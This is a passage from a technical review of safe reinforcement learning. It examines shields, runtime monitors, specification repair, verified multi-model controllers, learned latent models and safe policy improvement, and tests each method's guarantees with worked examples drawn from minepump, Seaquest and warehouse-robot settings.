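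The shield guarantees safety only once the learned machine reproduces all relevant behaviour of the real system. Waga and colleagues also assume that the system is deterministic once the agent's and environment's moves are fixed. In seven benchmarks, their shield reduced the number of training episodes with undesired behaviour, by 77% in a car-racing game but only 20% in a grid world with another robot. In that grid world, the final policy was safe in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% without a shield. They suggest that merging also blocked useful exploration.

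*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) allows random outcomes. Its algorithm merges two points if a statistical test finds no significant difference between what follows them, then turns the observed frequencies into probabilities. The paper reports that shields rebuilt as more data came in prevented many violations on slippery grids. But the probabilities are point estimates, so they don't provide the confidence guarantee of an interval MDP.

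### When the environment changes

Brorholt and colleagues assume that the environment stays the same, as Hoeffding's inequality requires. Suppose a robot brakes 2,000 times on a floor where it has a 1% chance of sliding, and it slides 20 times. The floor then wears down and the chance rises to 10%. After 200 more attempts and 20 more slides, the pooled estimate is $40/2200$, or 1.8%. For $\delta=0.0001$, the Hoeffding interval ends at about 6.6%, so it excludes the true value of 10% despite a stated confidence of 99.99%. The interval won't include 10% until the robot has made about 4,500 attempts on the worn floor. A Clopper-Pearson interval is narrower and would miss by more, ending at about 3.2%.

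One remedy is to use only a window of recent data. Another is to discount old observations. Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, multiply all old counts by a factor $\lambda<1$ before adding each new observation:

$$c_j\leftarrow\lambda\,c_j+\begin{cases}1&\text{if outcome }j\text{ occurred}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The estimated probability of outcome $j$ is $c_j$ divided by the sum of the counts. Suilen and colleagues instead limit $m$, the number of past observations that a linearly updated interval can represent. In the example, the methods give the following results after the 200 new attempts:

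| Method | Estimate | Interval | Includes the true 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 1.8% | 0–6.6% | no |
| Last 200 attempts | 10% | 0–26% | yes |
| Discounted counts, $\lambda=0.99$ | 8.8% | 0–25% | yes |
| Linearly updated, no limit on $m$ | – | 1.8–2.3% | no |
| Linearly updated, $m$ limited to 100 and 200 | – | 7.0–7.2% | no |

The first three intervals use Hoeffding's inequality, adjusted for the weights in the discounted case. The last two assume one update before the change and one after it. Limiting $m$ makes the interval move quickly, and another 200 attempts would bring it to about 9%. But the interval stays very narrow while it is still wrong, so a robust shield that relied on it would underestimate the uncertainty.

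The window and discounted counts give intervals that better reflect the uncertainty, but those intervals stay wide however long the environment stays the same. If the chance of sliding stayed at 1%, the window's upper bound would still be around 17%, so a robust shield with a 5% limit would never allow the action. Getting the upper bound down to 5% takes a window of about 3,100 attempts with Hoeffding's inequality, or about 400 with Clopper-Pearson. The guarantee is only useful if the environment usually stays the same for that long. A window that contains data from before and after a change can still give a misleading interval.

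Suilen and colleagues tested their limit on $m$ by swapping the probabilities of two actions in the 30-state chain after between 100 and 100,000 runs. Their method was the only one tested that found the optimal policy both before and after the swap, and lower limits made it adapt faster. The agent also had to keep choosing some actions at random. They left PAC intervals out of this test because the PAC guarantees "lose all meaning" when the probabilities change.

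That exploration matters because the robot learns about changes only from the actions it takes. It eventually finds out if an allowed action becomes more dangerous, but it collects no new data about a blocked action that has become safe unless it sometimes ignores the shield.

Pranger and colleagues tested discounted counts on traffic lights, using a shield that balances queues instead of preventing accidents. In one simulation, traffic from one direction rose sharply after 500 seconds, and the shield recomputed its model every 500 seconds. It reduced total waiting time by orders of magnitude compared with a controller that switched the lights at fixed intervals. They got similar results for six junctions in Helsinki after a simulated highway closure. They didn't compare the adaptive shield with one that never updates, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from adapting.

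They used $\lambda=0.3$, which gives the latest observation 70% of the weight. This may work for queues, but a single slide would raise the estimated risk of sliding when braking to about 70%. A shield against rare accidents needs to give older observations much more weight.

A system could also keep all its data until a statistical test detects a change, then discard the data from before the change. This would work well in the braking example, because 20 slides in 200 attempts would be almost impossible at a rate of 1%, but a rise from 1% to 1.5% would take far longer to detect.

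All these ways of reweighting data assume that the transition graph stays the same. If forklifts start using a corridor and the model has no transition for this, the model fixes the probability at zero, and reweighting the old counts can't correct it.

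## Detecting broken assumptions and repairing the specification

A runtime monitor is a program that checks each observed step against the model's assumptions. For example, if the model has no transition for a forklift entering a corridor, the monitor detects a contradiction the first time one enters. This only helps if the agent then has something better to rely on, such as another model, an estimate of the new dynamics or a weaker specification.

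### What a finite run can refute

A monitor observes only a finite part of a run, so it can refute safety assumptions but not liveness assumptions. In the minepump, a single reading of high water together with methane refutes assumption 2, that the two never coincide. Refuting assumption 1, that two consecutive steps of pumping clear the high water, takes three steps, with the pump running for the first two and the water still high at the third. The monitor can't confirm either assumption, because the next step might break it.

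The liveness version of the minepump also assumes that methane is absent for two consecutive steps infinitely often. Two such steps let the pump run twice in a row, which is enough to clear the water. No finite record can contradict this assumption, so Georgescu and colleagues suggest that the monitor should warn when no methane-free window has appeared for a long time, but not trigger a repair.

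In their simulation, methane clears with probability 1/4 at each step and returns with probability 1/6. Starting from a step with methane, the chance of going 50 steps without a two-step window is about 2 in 100,000, so a monitor that waits that long before warning would rarely raise a false alarm. But this calculation uses probabilities that aren't in the specification and may have changed. An engineer could instead assume that a window appears at least every 50 steps. Because this is a safety assumption, a monitor can detect a violation, but the assumption is also stronger and will occasionally fail in a mine where nothing has changed.

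### Carrying a proof to runtime

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) apply monitoring to machines that move continuously, such as cars. They model the system as a repeated cycle in which a control program picks an action and differential equations describe the motion until the next choice. An engineer uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that any number of cycles from an allowed starting state leads only to safe states. The verified controller usually permits several actions in each state, and reinforcement learning chooses among them.

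The ModelPlex method turns the verified model into two arithmetic tests and proves them correct. The controller monitor tests whether the verified controller permits a proposed action, and the model monitor tests whether the latest movement fits the model's differential equations. Suppose a warehouse robot travelling at 2 m/s brakes for one second, and the model gives a deceleration of 1 m/s². The robot should then be moving at 1 m/s and have covered 1.5 m. If it is still moving at 1.6 m/s because the floor is wet, the model monitor returns "false".

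While the model monitor returns "true", the agent may choose only actions that pass the controller monitor. After a mismatch, it may choose any action until a later movement fits the model. The safety theorem covers only environments the model describes accurately. A mismatch may leave the robot in a state from which even the verified controller can't avoid a collision, so switching the controller monitor back on doesn't restore the safety guarantee.

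Fulton and Platzer trained an agent for 100,000 steps to drive a simulated car behind another car without hitting it or losing it. They then tested it from 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. Ordinary Q-learning crashed from 10,492 of them, and the monitored agent from none. However, the monitored agent fell too far behind from 12,375 states and followed the other car properly from only 473. When the simulator moved the cars closer together at random 5% of the time, which the model didn't include, the monitored agent crashed from 5 starting states and ordinary Q-learning from 10,561.

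They also tried rewarding the agent for returning to situations the model describes. With random disturbances 50% of the time, this reduced the number of starting states that led to a crash from 41 to 34. The gain is small and experimental, and there is no proof covering the period after a mismatch.

### Keeping several candidate models

One improvement is to prepare for more than one environment. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with a set of candidate models, each with its own verified controller and monitors. At each step, the agent may take an action only if every remaining candidate permits it. When a movement contradicts a candidate, the algorithm discards it.

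Suppose a robot's deceleration could be 1 m/s² on a dry floor, 0.5 on a damp one or 0.25 on a wet one. At speed $v$ and deceleration $B$, the stopping distance is $v^2/(2B)$:

| Candidate | Deceleration | Stopping distance at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 1 m/s² | 2 m |
| Damp floor | 0.5 m/s² | 4 m |
| Wet floor | 0.25 m/s² | 8 m |

At first the robot must brake at least 8 m before any obstacle. If it brakes once in an open area and slows down at 1 m/s², the monitors rule out the damp and wet floors, and it can then wait until it is 2 m away to brake. More data loosen the constraints, just as they do when a robust shield's intervals narrow. But here a single clear observation can eliminate a candidate model, because the models don't involve probabilities.

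The main theorem guarantees that the agent always stays safe if at least one candidate model is accurate, meaning that it allows everything the real system does. An accurate model can also allow more. For example, a model with an unknown disturbance between two bounds is accurate if the real disturbance stays within them. Observations never contradict an accurate model, so the algorithm never discards it. Every action must therefore be one that the model's verified controller permits, so the model's safety proof applies to the whole run.

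Fulton and Platzer produce the candidates with automatic procedures that change a model and its safety proof together. One fills in an unknown parameter, such as the braking force. Another adds a disturbance to the motion and makes the controller more conservative to compensate. A third makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle. Yet another learns a simple model and its controller from recorded data. Engineers would normally run these procedures before deployment, because updating the proofs takes a lot of computation.

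A variant of the algorithm seeks out actions that would give different results under different candidates. It considers only actions that all remaining candidates permit, so it avoids the accidents that a robust shield causes when the agent tries blocked actions at random. Fulton and Platzer prove that this variant eventually eliminates every false candidate if, for each one, every state has a safe action that would expose it. This is a strong condition. If the only way to tell two floors apart is to brake hard next to a shelf, the robot has to keep both candidates and the larger safety distance.

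In a test with an adaptive cruise control whose acceleration was off by an unknown factor, the agent with several candidate models had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while the 2018 method had 204. The factor stayed the same throughout each episode, and the candidates in the experiments included the true model by design.

### When no candidate is true

The theorem gives no protection if every candidate is wrong. Some false candidates may fit the observations for a long time, and the agent then obeys constraints that may not prevent a collision. The result is worse if the algorithm eventually discards all of them. The published algorithm allows an action if every remaining candidate permits it, so when none remain, it allows every action, even though none is known to be safe. An engineer can easily add a rule that hands control to a backup when no candidates remain, but the proof doesn't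 cover what happens after that.

This can happen even if the original set contained every relevant model. Suppose the robot has ruled out the damp and wet floors, and then someone spills water. The robot starts to brake 2 m from a shelf, decelerates at 0.5 m/s² and hits it at about 1.4 m/s. The damp-floor model would have prevented the collision, but the algorithm discarded that model when the floor was dry.

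One remedy is to restore the full set from time to time. Fulton and Platzer do this whenever the agent moves from one part of a task to the next, for example when a car has crossed an intersection and approaches a pedestrian crossing. The theorem then still holds if every state in which one part can end is a safe starting state for the next. The robot must therefore be at least 8 m from any obstacle whenever the set is restored. Another remedy is to use a single model that allows any deceleration between 0.25 and 1 m/s² at any time. That model remains accurate after the spill, but the robot can never use the shorter distance.

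### Inferring the new dynamics

A list of candidates works best for a few clearly different environments. Friction, mass and gravity can take any value in a range, and the combinations quickly become too many to list. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, therefore estimate the dynamics directly from recent movements. They train a small number of neural networks $g_1,\dots,g_k$ in advance on data from many environments, and predict the next state as

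$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^k b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t)$$

In a new environment, only the coefficients $b_i$ change. The program fits them to the latest transitions by least squares, which is fast enough to do while the robot moves. The policy also receives the coefficients as input, so it can adapt without retraining.

The shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead and leaves a margin for prediction error. It sets the margin by conformal prediction, which uses the size of past errors to bound the next one. For a failure probability $\delta$ and $t$ past errors, the bound $\Gamma$ is the $\lceil(t+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$-th smallest error. With 100 errors and $\delta=2\%$, this is the 99th smallest. If that error is 3 cm, the shield requires 6 cm of extra clearance, because the predicted positions of the robot and the obstacle could each be off by 3 cm. If no sampled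 action has enough clearance, the shield picks the one with the most.

Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

$$\delta+\bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta)$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ is the average probability that no action has enough clearance. With $\delta=2\%$ and $\bar\epsilon=5\%$, the bound is 6.9%. Nothing in the theorem limits $\bar\epsilon$, so the bound could be as high as 100%. Even with $\bar\epsilon=0$, a warehouse robot could have an average of two unsafe steps in every 100-step delivery. This is much weaker than the guarantee for a set of candidates that includes an accurate model, which rules out unsafe states entirely.

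The proof also assumes that the error bound holds with probability $1-\delta$ at every step. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this if past and future errors are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability doesn't depend on their order. A moving robot's errors aren't exchangeable because they depend on where it goes. Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version that adjusts the margin as errors come in, and assume that it stays well calibrated. They apply no margin during the first 100 steps of each episode, when they are still collecting errors and the robot knows least about its environment.

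They tested two simulated robots on four tasks each, with gravity, friction and other parameters changing from episode to episode. The shield, combined with a penalty during training for actions with a high expected cost, made episodes take 5% to 45% longer to run. They report that this combined method balanced reward and safety better than six other methods in environments outside the training range and with extra obstacles, even though those methods received the true parameters. Its advantage is less clear in the separate results for different numbers of sampled actions, where it had a lower violation rate than the underlying learning algorithm in 19 of 32 cases (eight tasks with four sample sizes each). Each result comes from only three training runs, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

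With another learning algorithm, the violation rate on one task fell from 13.4% to between 2.0% and 4.3%. But the training penalty alone reduced it to 2.2%, so the shield probably contributed little there. The parameters also stayed the same within each episode, so these experiments don't show how well the shield would work if a spill occurred during a delivery.

### Repairing a GR(1) specification

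Changing coefficients can describe a slippery floor, but not a new logical possibility such as high water and methane occurring together. Georgescu and colleagues deal with such changes by rewriting the GR(1) specification while the agent is running. Their method combines a monitor, a synthesis tool and inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that finds logical rules consistent with given examples. In the minepump, it works as follows:

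1. **Detect the violation.** The monitor observes high water and methane together, which contradicts assumption 2. The agent pauses.
2. **Weaken the assumption.** The learner looks for a weaker set of assumptions that allows the observed run. Here it simply removes assumption 2.
3. **Test realizability.** The synthesis tool checks whether a controller can still meet both guarantees. It can't, because after high water and methane together the pump would have to be both on and off.
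4. **Extract a counter-strategy.** The tool returns a strategy for the environment that forces a violation, in this case by raising both signals at once.
5. **Weaken a guarantee.** The learner uses the counter-strategy as an example of behaviour that the new guarantees must tolerate. It may need several rounds, each with a new counter-strategy.
6. **Resynthesise.** The tool computes a new winning region and shield, and the agent continues.

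The repaired version of guarantee 1 is

$$G\big((\text{highwater}\wedge\neg\text{methane})\to X\,\text{pump}\big)$$

The pump now has to run after high water only if there was no methane. Guarantee 2 still requires the pump to be off after methane, so it must be off after high water with methane. The system has a legal next move for every combination of signals, and the winning region contains all eight states.

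Some violations can be repaired without weakening a guarantee. If the pump loses power and two steps of pumping no longer clear the water, the monitor detects that assumption 1 is false. The two original guarantees don't depend on this assumption, so they remain realizable without it and the repair stops after step 3. If the specification also required that high water always eventually clears, the repair would have to continue past step 3, because no controller can ensure that with a pump that may not work.

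The learner tries small changes first and removes a guarantee only if no smaller change makes the specification realizable. The result is a short list of altered rules that an engineer can read to see which assumption was wrong. The engineer could not tell this from a new set of coefficients.

### Results in the minepump and Seaquest

For the minepump, Georgescu and colleagues trained DQN agents in the simulation without coinciding signals and tested them in the one with them. An episode counted as compliant only if it satisfied guarantee 2 and the repaired version of guarantee 1 at every step. The agents' results are averages over 10 training runs:

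| Controller | Reward | Compliant episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Original fixed strategy | −821 | 0% |
| Repaired fixed strategy | −1,018 | 100% |
| DQN without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| DQN with a static shield | −747 | 0% |
| DQN with the adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |

The adaptive shield matched the repaired fixed strategy's compliance at about three quarters of the cost, because the agent could choose when to pump whenever the rules allowed it. It scored 18 points lower than the static shield, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

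The static shield performed better than its score of 0% suggests. It enforced both original guarantees whenever it could, and stayed in the winning region 99% of the time. When the guarantees conflicted, it let the agent decide. The agent always put guarantee 1 first, so every episode contained at least one step of pumping after methane. This is a serious fault in a mine, but it comes from one missing rule about which guarantee has priority. An engineer who anticipated the conflict could have added that rule before training.

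The second test used Seaquest, the Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface for air. In the specification, a full tank holds 64 units of oxygen and the submarine moves 4 units of depth per step. The submarine normally uses 1 unit of oxygen per step, but in the test this rate doubled during a dive. The adaptive shield kept the submarine from running out of oxygen in 100% of test episodes, while the static shield did so in 0%. A shield given the repaired specification before training also complied fully.

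The repair kept the oxygen rule but dropped two of the four rescue goals. A return trip to depth $d$ takes $d/2$ steps, which now uses $d$ units of oxygen. A 64-unit tank still holds enough for the divers at depths 24 and 44, but not for those at 68 and 92. The repair is sensible and shows how readable the method's output can be.

However, rewards fell sharply for all agents after the change, with or without the shield. Georgescu and colleagues suggest that the agents had memorised good routes for the old oxygen rate and might need retraining. Two standard algorithms that learn to limit violations also kept the submarine in the winning region throughout, without any shield. The minepump is better evidence for the adaptive shield, because both algorithms almost always broke the rules there.

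### Is the current state still winning?

After a repair, the agent has to continue from its current state. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the new assumptions allow the observed run, that the new specification is realizable, and that the new assumptions and guarantees are no stronger than the old ones. They conclude that the current state lies in the new winning region, so the agent can continue safely.

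This conclusion doesn't follow. Realizability means that the system can win from the allowed *starting* states. The old shield kept the run in the old winning region, which the synthesis tool had computed under stronger assumptions. Weaker assumptions give the environment more moves, so the system may no longer be able to win from some states in that region. The proof misses this because it assumes that the new shield chose the actions in the run so far.

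Seaquest provides a counterexample. Suppose the submarine is at depth 92 with 40 units of oxygen. It needs 23 steps to surface, so under the old assumptions it is safe with 17 units to spare. If the rate of oxygen use then doubles, surfacing takes 46 units, and the submarine runs out before it reaches the surface. The run satisfied the old guarantees up to the moment the rate doubled. The repaired specification can also still be realizable, since a new shield starting at the surface could keep the submarine from going so deep.

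In the experiment, the rate changed when the submarine had 48 units left. By then it had dived for at most 16 steps, so it needed at most 32 units to surface and could always get back. The 100% score therefore depends partly on when the change happened.

To detect the problem, the program only has to check whether the current state is in the new winning region, which synthesis computes anyway. If it isn't, changing the specification can't restore the lost oxygen, but a backup controller can try to limit the damage.

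### Violations that come before the repair

A repair can begin only after the monitor observes a violation. In the minepump example this is early enough, because the dangerous action comes one step after the signals and the agent pauses in between. But if a delivery robot's model assumes that no forklift ever enters a corridor, the first violation may be a forklift directly in front of the robot, or the collision itself, and the repair then protects only later deliveries.

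Pausing the agent is also harmless in a simulation, but water would keep flowing into a real mine during the pause. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exchanges between the learner and the synthesis tool could become a bottleneck when specifications are large or repairs are frequent. A real system would need a safe fallback during repairs, and engineers would have to verify it without relying on the broken assumption.

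### Choosing which guarantee gives way

Once assumption 2 is gone, weakening either guarantee would make the minepump specification realizable. The pump could stay off after methane and let the water rise, or it could run despite the methane. The two repairs are equally good logically, but Georgescu and colleagues choose the first because they consider pumping after methane highly dangerous. This choice relies on human judgement because the counter-strategy contains no information about whether an explosion or a flood is worse.

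Their measure of success includes the same judgement, because they score every controller against the repaired guarantees. The 100% score therefore means that the adaptive shield followed the weaker guarantees. No controller could have followed the original ones after high water and methane occurred together. If the learner had weakened guarantee 2 instead, the new shield would have enforced its own specification just as reliably but could have scored 0%.

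The chosen repair carries a risk of flooding. At the highest inflow in the simulation, water rises from the high-water mark to the maximum level in four steps, the average length of a methane episode. The simulation deducts 1 point for each step of high water, but in a real mine a flood might be as deadly as an explosion. Engineers should therefore rank the guarantees before deployment and mark those that no automatic repair may weaken.

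### Liveness that remains possible

Georgescu and colleagues say their shield preserves liveness, meaning only that the agent can still reach its goals from every state in the winning region. The submarine may keep refilling its tank and never rescue a diver, just as the robot could wait at the dock forever. A perfect score for avoiding empty tanks wouldn't reveal this. In Seaquest, the repair also kept liveness achievable partly by deleting the two goals that the agent could no longer reach.

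At the 2026 AAMAS conference, Anand, Nayak and colleagues presented a stronger kind of shield that enforces liveness as well as safety. It uses strategy templates, which describe many winning strategies at once, so the shield can steer the agent towards a goal while interfering as little as possible. Such a shield would prevent the submarine from refilling forever, but it would still need a specification whose assumptions hold.

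### Changes that the specification has no words for

The Seaquest repair was easier because the engineers had foreseen the change. The specification already contained a variable for the faster oxygen rate, a rule for how much oxygen that rate uses, and, for each oxygen level, an assumption that the faster rate doesn't start at that level. The repair removed only the assumption for level 49.

This is the smallest change that fits the observation, but it generalises poorly. The new shield still relies on the assumption that the faster rate can't start at level 41, so it could allow a dive that ends with the submarine at depth 92 and 40 units of oxygen. An engineer would probably conclude from one violation that the faster rate can start at any level. A learner that always prefers the smallest change has to discover this level by level, and could lose the submarine in the process.

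The repair also works only with the variables in the specification. It can remove a rule about methane and water because both have sensors and variables. If carbon monoxide leaks into the mine and no variable represents it, the readings still satisfy every assumption, and the monitor never reports a violation.

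## Learned world models and how their errors limit safe improvement

Engineers chose the variables in the minepump specification by hand, but a warehouse robot that steers by camera has no such list. There are about $10^{17{,}000}$ possible greyscale images of 84 × 84 pixels with 256 brightness levels, so the robot will almost never see the same image twice. Counting transitions, as an interval MDP requires, would give about one visit per state, which is too few for useful bounds.

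The usual solution is to learn a compressed model. A neural network called an encoder maps each image to one of a limited number of latent states, and the agent learns a small MDP over those states. A model checker can analyse the small MDP completely. How well the result applies to the real warehouse depends on the abstraction error, which is the gap between the small MDP and the warehouse.

### A compressed model that a verifier can check

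Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, start from a policy that a deep learning algorithm has already trained. They run it in an environment with unknown dynamics, record what happens and train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. This produces an encoder $\phi$, a latent MDP with its own transition probabilities $\bar P$ and rewards $\bar R$, and a simplified copy of the policy, $\bar\pi$, that takes only the latent state as input.

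The copy $\bar\pi$ can run in the latent MDP, where it reads the latent state directly, and in the real environment, where the encoder first translates each observation into a latent state. A model checker can therefore calculate how likely $\bar\pi$ is to cause a collision in the latent MDP, and a bound on the abstraction error turns this result into a guarantee about the real environment. The guarantee covers only $\bar\pi$, so the robot has to use it instead of the original policy.

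The method reserves some bits of each latent state for labels such as "collision", so compression can't merge a collision with a near miss. Engineers must supply the function that assigns these labels.

### Bisimulation and the two losses

Bisimulation is the standard definition of when two states behave identically. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and rewards, and each action has the same probability of leading from either state to any given group of bisimilar states. This is essentially the earlier condition on a shield's abstraction, with rewards added. Bisimilar states have the same value and the same probability of satisfying any temporal formula.

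Exact bisimulation is too strict for learned models. If a robot slides with probability 1% on one patch of floor and 1.01% on another, the two patches aren't bisimilar. Researchers therefore use a bisimulation distance, the largest difference between two states' values over a given family of discounted properties. It is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar.

Computing this distance is intractable for a large environment, but two simpler quantities bound it. The reward loss and the transition loss are

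$$L_R=\mathbb{E}\,\big|R(s,a)-\bar R(\phi(s),a)\big|,\qquad L_P=\mathbb{E}\;W\big(\phi P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,\bar P(\cdot\mid\phi(s),a)\big)$$

Both are averages over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in the real environment. $\phi P$ is the real distribution over next latent states, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least probability, weighted by the distance it moves, that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If all latent states are equally far apart, $W$ is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong states. For example, if an action really leads to the aisle 90% of the time and to the crossing 10%, and the model gives 95% and 5%, the loss for that action is 0.05.

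For the discounted probability of reaching a labelled state, Delgrange and colleagues prove that the average difference between the real environment and the latent model is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,L_P}{1-\gamma}$$

Each step can add an error of up to $L_P$, and the discount weights sum to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this factor is 99. A transition loss of 0.0001 gives an average error of at most about 1 percentage point, while a loss of 0.0102 allows an error of 100 points, which makes the bound uninformative. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the bound grows without limit, so it doesn't cover an ordinary undiscounted probability of collision.

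The bound also applies only to the average error over the states the policy visits. Bounding the error at a single state requires dividing that average by how often the policy visits the state. If episodes last 100 steps and each begins at the dock, the dock accounts for 1 step in 100, so the 1-point average error allows an error of up to 99 points there. The bound is useless for a corner of the warehouse that the robot enters once in 10,000 steps.

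### How accurate the latent models were

Delgrange and colleagues tested the method on five standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. Their latent models used 9 to 16 bits per state, giving 512 to 65,536 states, few enough for current model checkers to handle. The simplified policies eventually earned about as much reward as the originals.

But the measured transition loss was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. The paper treats these values as bounds on the difference in value, but its own formula for reaching a labelled state multiplies the loss by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Even at a loss of 0.2, that bound is informative only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.83, a horizon of about six steps.

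Part of the problem is that the loss estimate counts genuine randomness as error. Nobody can observe the full distribution of next states, so the estimate averages $1-\bar P$, where $\bar P$ is the probability the model gave to the latent state that actually followed. This never understates the loss on average, but it can overstate it. Suppose braking makes a robot slide 10% of the time, and the model has exactly the right probabilities. The true loss is zero, but the estimated loss is $1-(0.9^2+0.1^2)=0.18$, and more data will not reduce that estimate. Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge this effect and expect the true loss to be lower than the estimate in many cases.

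Estimating both losses to within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence takes about 33,400 steps, however many states the environment has. But the factor of 99 also multiplies the sampling error, so estimating the final bound to within 1 percentage point at $\gamma=0.99$ would take about 330 million steps.

Training was also difficult because autoencoders of this type tend to map every observation to the same latent state. Preventing this required extra penalty terms, a carefully timed schedule and a special selection of training data. In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) replace the training objective with one that includes the two losses directly. They report that the new objective needs none of these measures, produces simplified policies up to 10 times faster and generally gives more accurate models. They also used the latent models to verify time-to-failure properties,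 which concern how soon a policy reaches a failure state.

### Accepting an update only if every plausible model agrees

So far, the verifier has assessed a fixed policy. A learning agent tries to improve its policy, but the model it uses to predict the improvement may be wrong. Classical safe policy improvement addresses this problem for small environments in which the agent can count visits to every state.

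Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, start from a fixed dataset and the baseline policy $\pi_b$ that collected it. From the data they estimate an MDP $\hat M$ and define a set $\Xi$ of plausible MDPs, whose transition probabilities and rewards all lie within a margin of the estimates. The margin for each state and action shrinks as the number of visits grows. If $\rho(\pi,M)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in model $M$, the aim is to find

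$$\max_\pi\ \rho(\pi,\hat M)\quad\text{such that}\quad\rho(\pi,M)\ge\rho(\pi_b,M)-\zeta\ \text{ for every }M\in\Xi$$

Here $\zeta$ is the loss the engineers are willing to tolerate. Suppose a robot normally uses the main corridor, and its few trips through a shortcut went well. Three models fit the data:

| Plausible model | Return, main corridor | Return, shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Light traffic everywhere | 8 | 10 |
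| Heavy traffic everywhere | 5 | 6 |
| Forklifts in the shortcut only | 8 | 2 |

Under the second model, heavy traffic lowers the return of both routes, but the shortcut's is still higher. The shortcut does worse than the corridor under the third model, so the robot keeps to the corridor. It can switch to the shortcut if further trips rule out the third model.

This protects the robot from a common failure, in which an algorithm that simply maximises return in $\hat M$ chooses actions whose predicted values are high only because the estimate is wrong. Such errors tend to be larger where data are scarce, so the algorithm favours the actions the agent knows least about.

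### Why this needs wide coverage

The best policy in $\hat M$ is safe in this sense if the dataset contains enough visits to every state-action pair. Laroche and colleagues derive the required number from earlier work:

$$N=\frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}$$

$V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of error. For a 5 × 5 grid with four actions, the size of their first test environment, with $\gamma=0.95$, returns of at most 1, a tolerated loss of 0.1 and $\delta=0.05$, the formula requires about 8.2 million visits to each of the 100 state-action pairs, even those that a sensible baseline avoids, such as driving into a wall. In all their experiments, at least one pair had so few visits that the margin allowed any transition probabilities.

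The solution, called SPIBB, copies the baseline policy wherever data are scarce. For every state-action pair with fewer than $N$ visits, the new policy must choose the action as often as the baseline does. Suppose the baseline goes straight at a crossing 50% of the time, left 30% and right 20%, and the data contain fewer than $N$ right turns there. The new policy still turns right 20% of the time, and it spends the other 80% on going straight or turning left, whichever has the higher estimated value.

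This removes the requirement that the data cover everything, because the engineer now chooses $N$, but the formal guarantee still depends on $N$. In the grid example, where no return can exceed 1, a threshold of 1,000 visits gives a tolerated loss of about 18 minus the improvement the model predicts. The method does much better in practice than this bound suggests. Over 100,000 repetitions per environment, it beat the existing algorithms both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. Performance improved further in most tests with a variant that may also choose a rarely tried action less often than the baseline does, although this variant has no such guarantee.

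Later work relaxed some of the requirements. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the fixed threshold with a limit on policy change that tightens gradually as uncertainty grows. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) shows that the guarantee still holds when the baseline is unknown and must be estimated from the data.

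None of this helps a robot that sees only images. If almost every image is new, almost every count is 0 or 1, and SPIBB returns the baseline policy unchanged. Laroche and colleagues have a neural network version that uses estimated counts, but their proof covers only finite MDPs with exact counts.

### Two ways a learned model can mislead the agent

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends safe policy improvement to agents that learn an encoder, a world model and a policy together while they act. The paper first describes two failures, illustrating each with a small MDP.

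In the first, the model is wrong where the agent rarely goes. From a starting region, action $a_1$ leads towards a region that gives a reward of 1 per step, while action $a_2$ leads to a region where every action has a negative reward. The current policy almost never takes $a_2$, so the agent has hardly any data from the bad region. The learned model mistakenly gives one latent state there a reward of 20. If the real reward is −1 and that state makes up 1 in 10,000 data points, the mistake adds only about 0.002 to the average reward loss, but an agent that plans in this model will always choose $a_2$. The forklifts in the unexplored warehouse shortcut are an example of the same problem.

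In the second failure, the policy changes faster than the encoder. The agent reaches state $s_2$ with probability $1-\epsilon$ and state $s_3$ with probability $\epsilon$. Under the current policy, which nearly always plays $a_1$, the two states have almost the same value, so the encoder reasonably merges them. The agent then discovers that $a_2$ sometimes earns 2 points and switches to it in the merged state. But $a_2$ earns 2 points only in $s_2$. In $s_3$ it costs $2/\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and no discounting, the average return is

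$$0.9\times2-0.1\times20=-0.2$$

A warehouse robot's encoder might give wet and dry floors the same representation because the robot behaves the same on both at low speed. If the policy then learns to drive fast, the difference matters, but the encoder has already discarded it.

### Limiting how far the policy may move

Both failures involve an abrupt change of policy. Delgrange and colleagues therefore limit the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities. For a constant $C$ between 1 and 2, a new policy $\pi'$ is in the neighbourhood of $\pi$ if

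$$2-C\ \le\ \frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\ \le\ C$$

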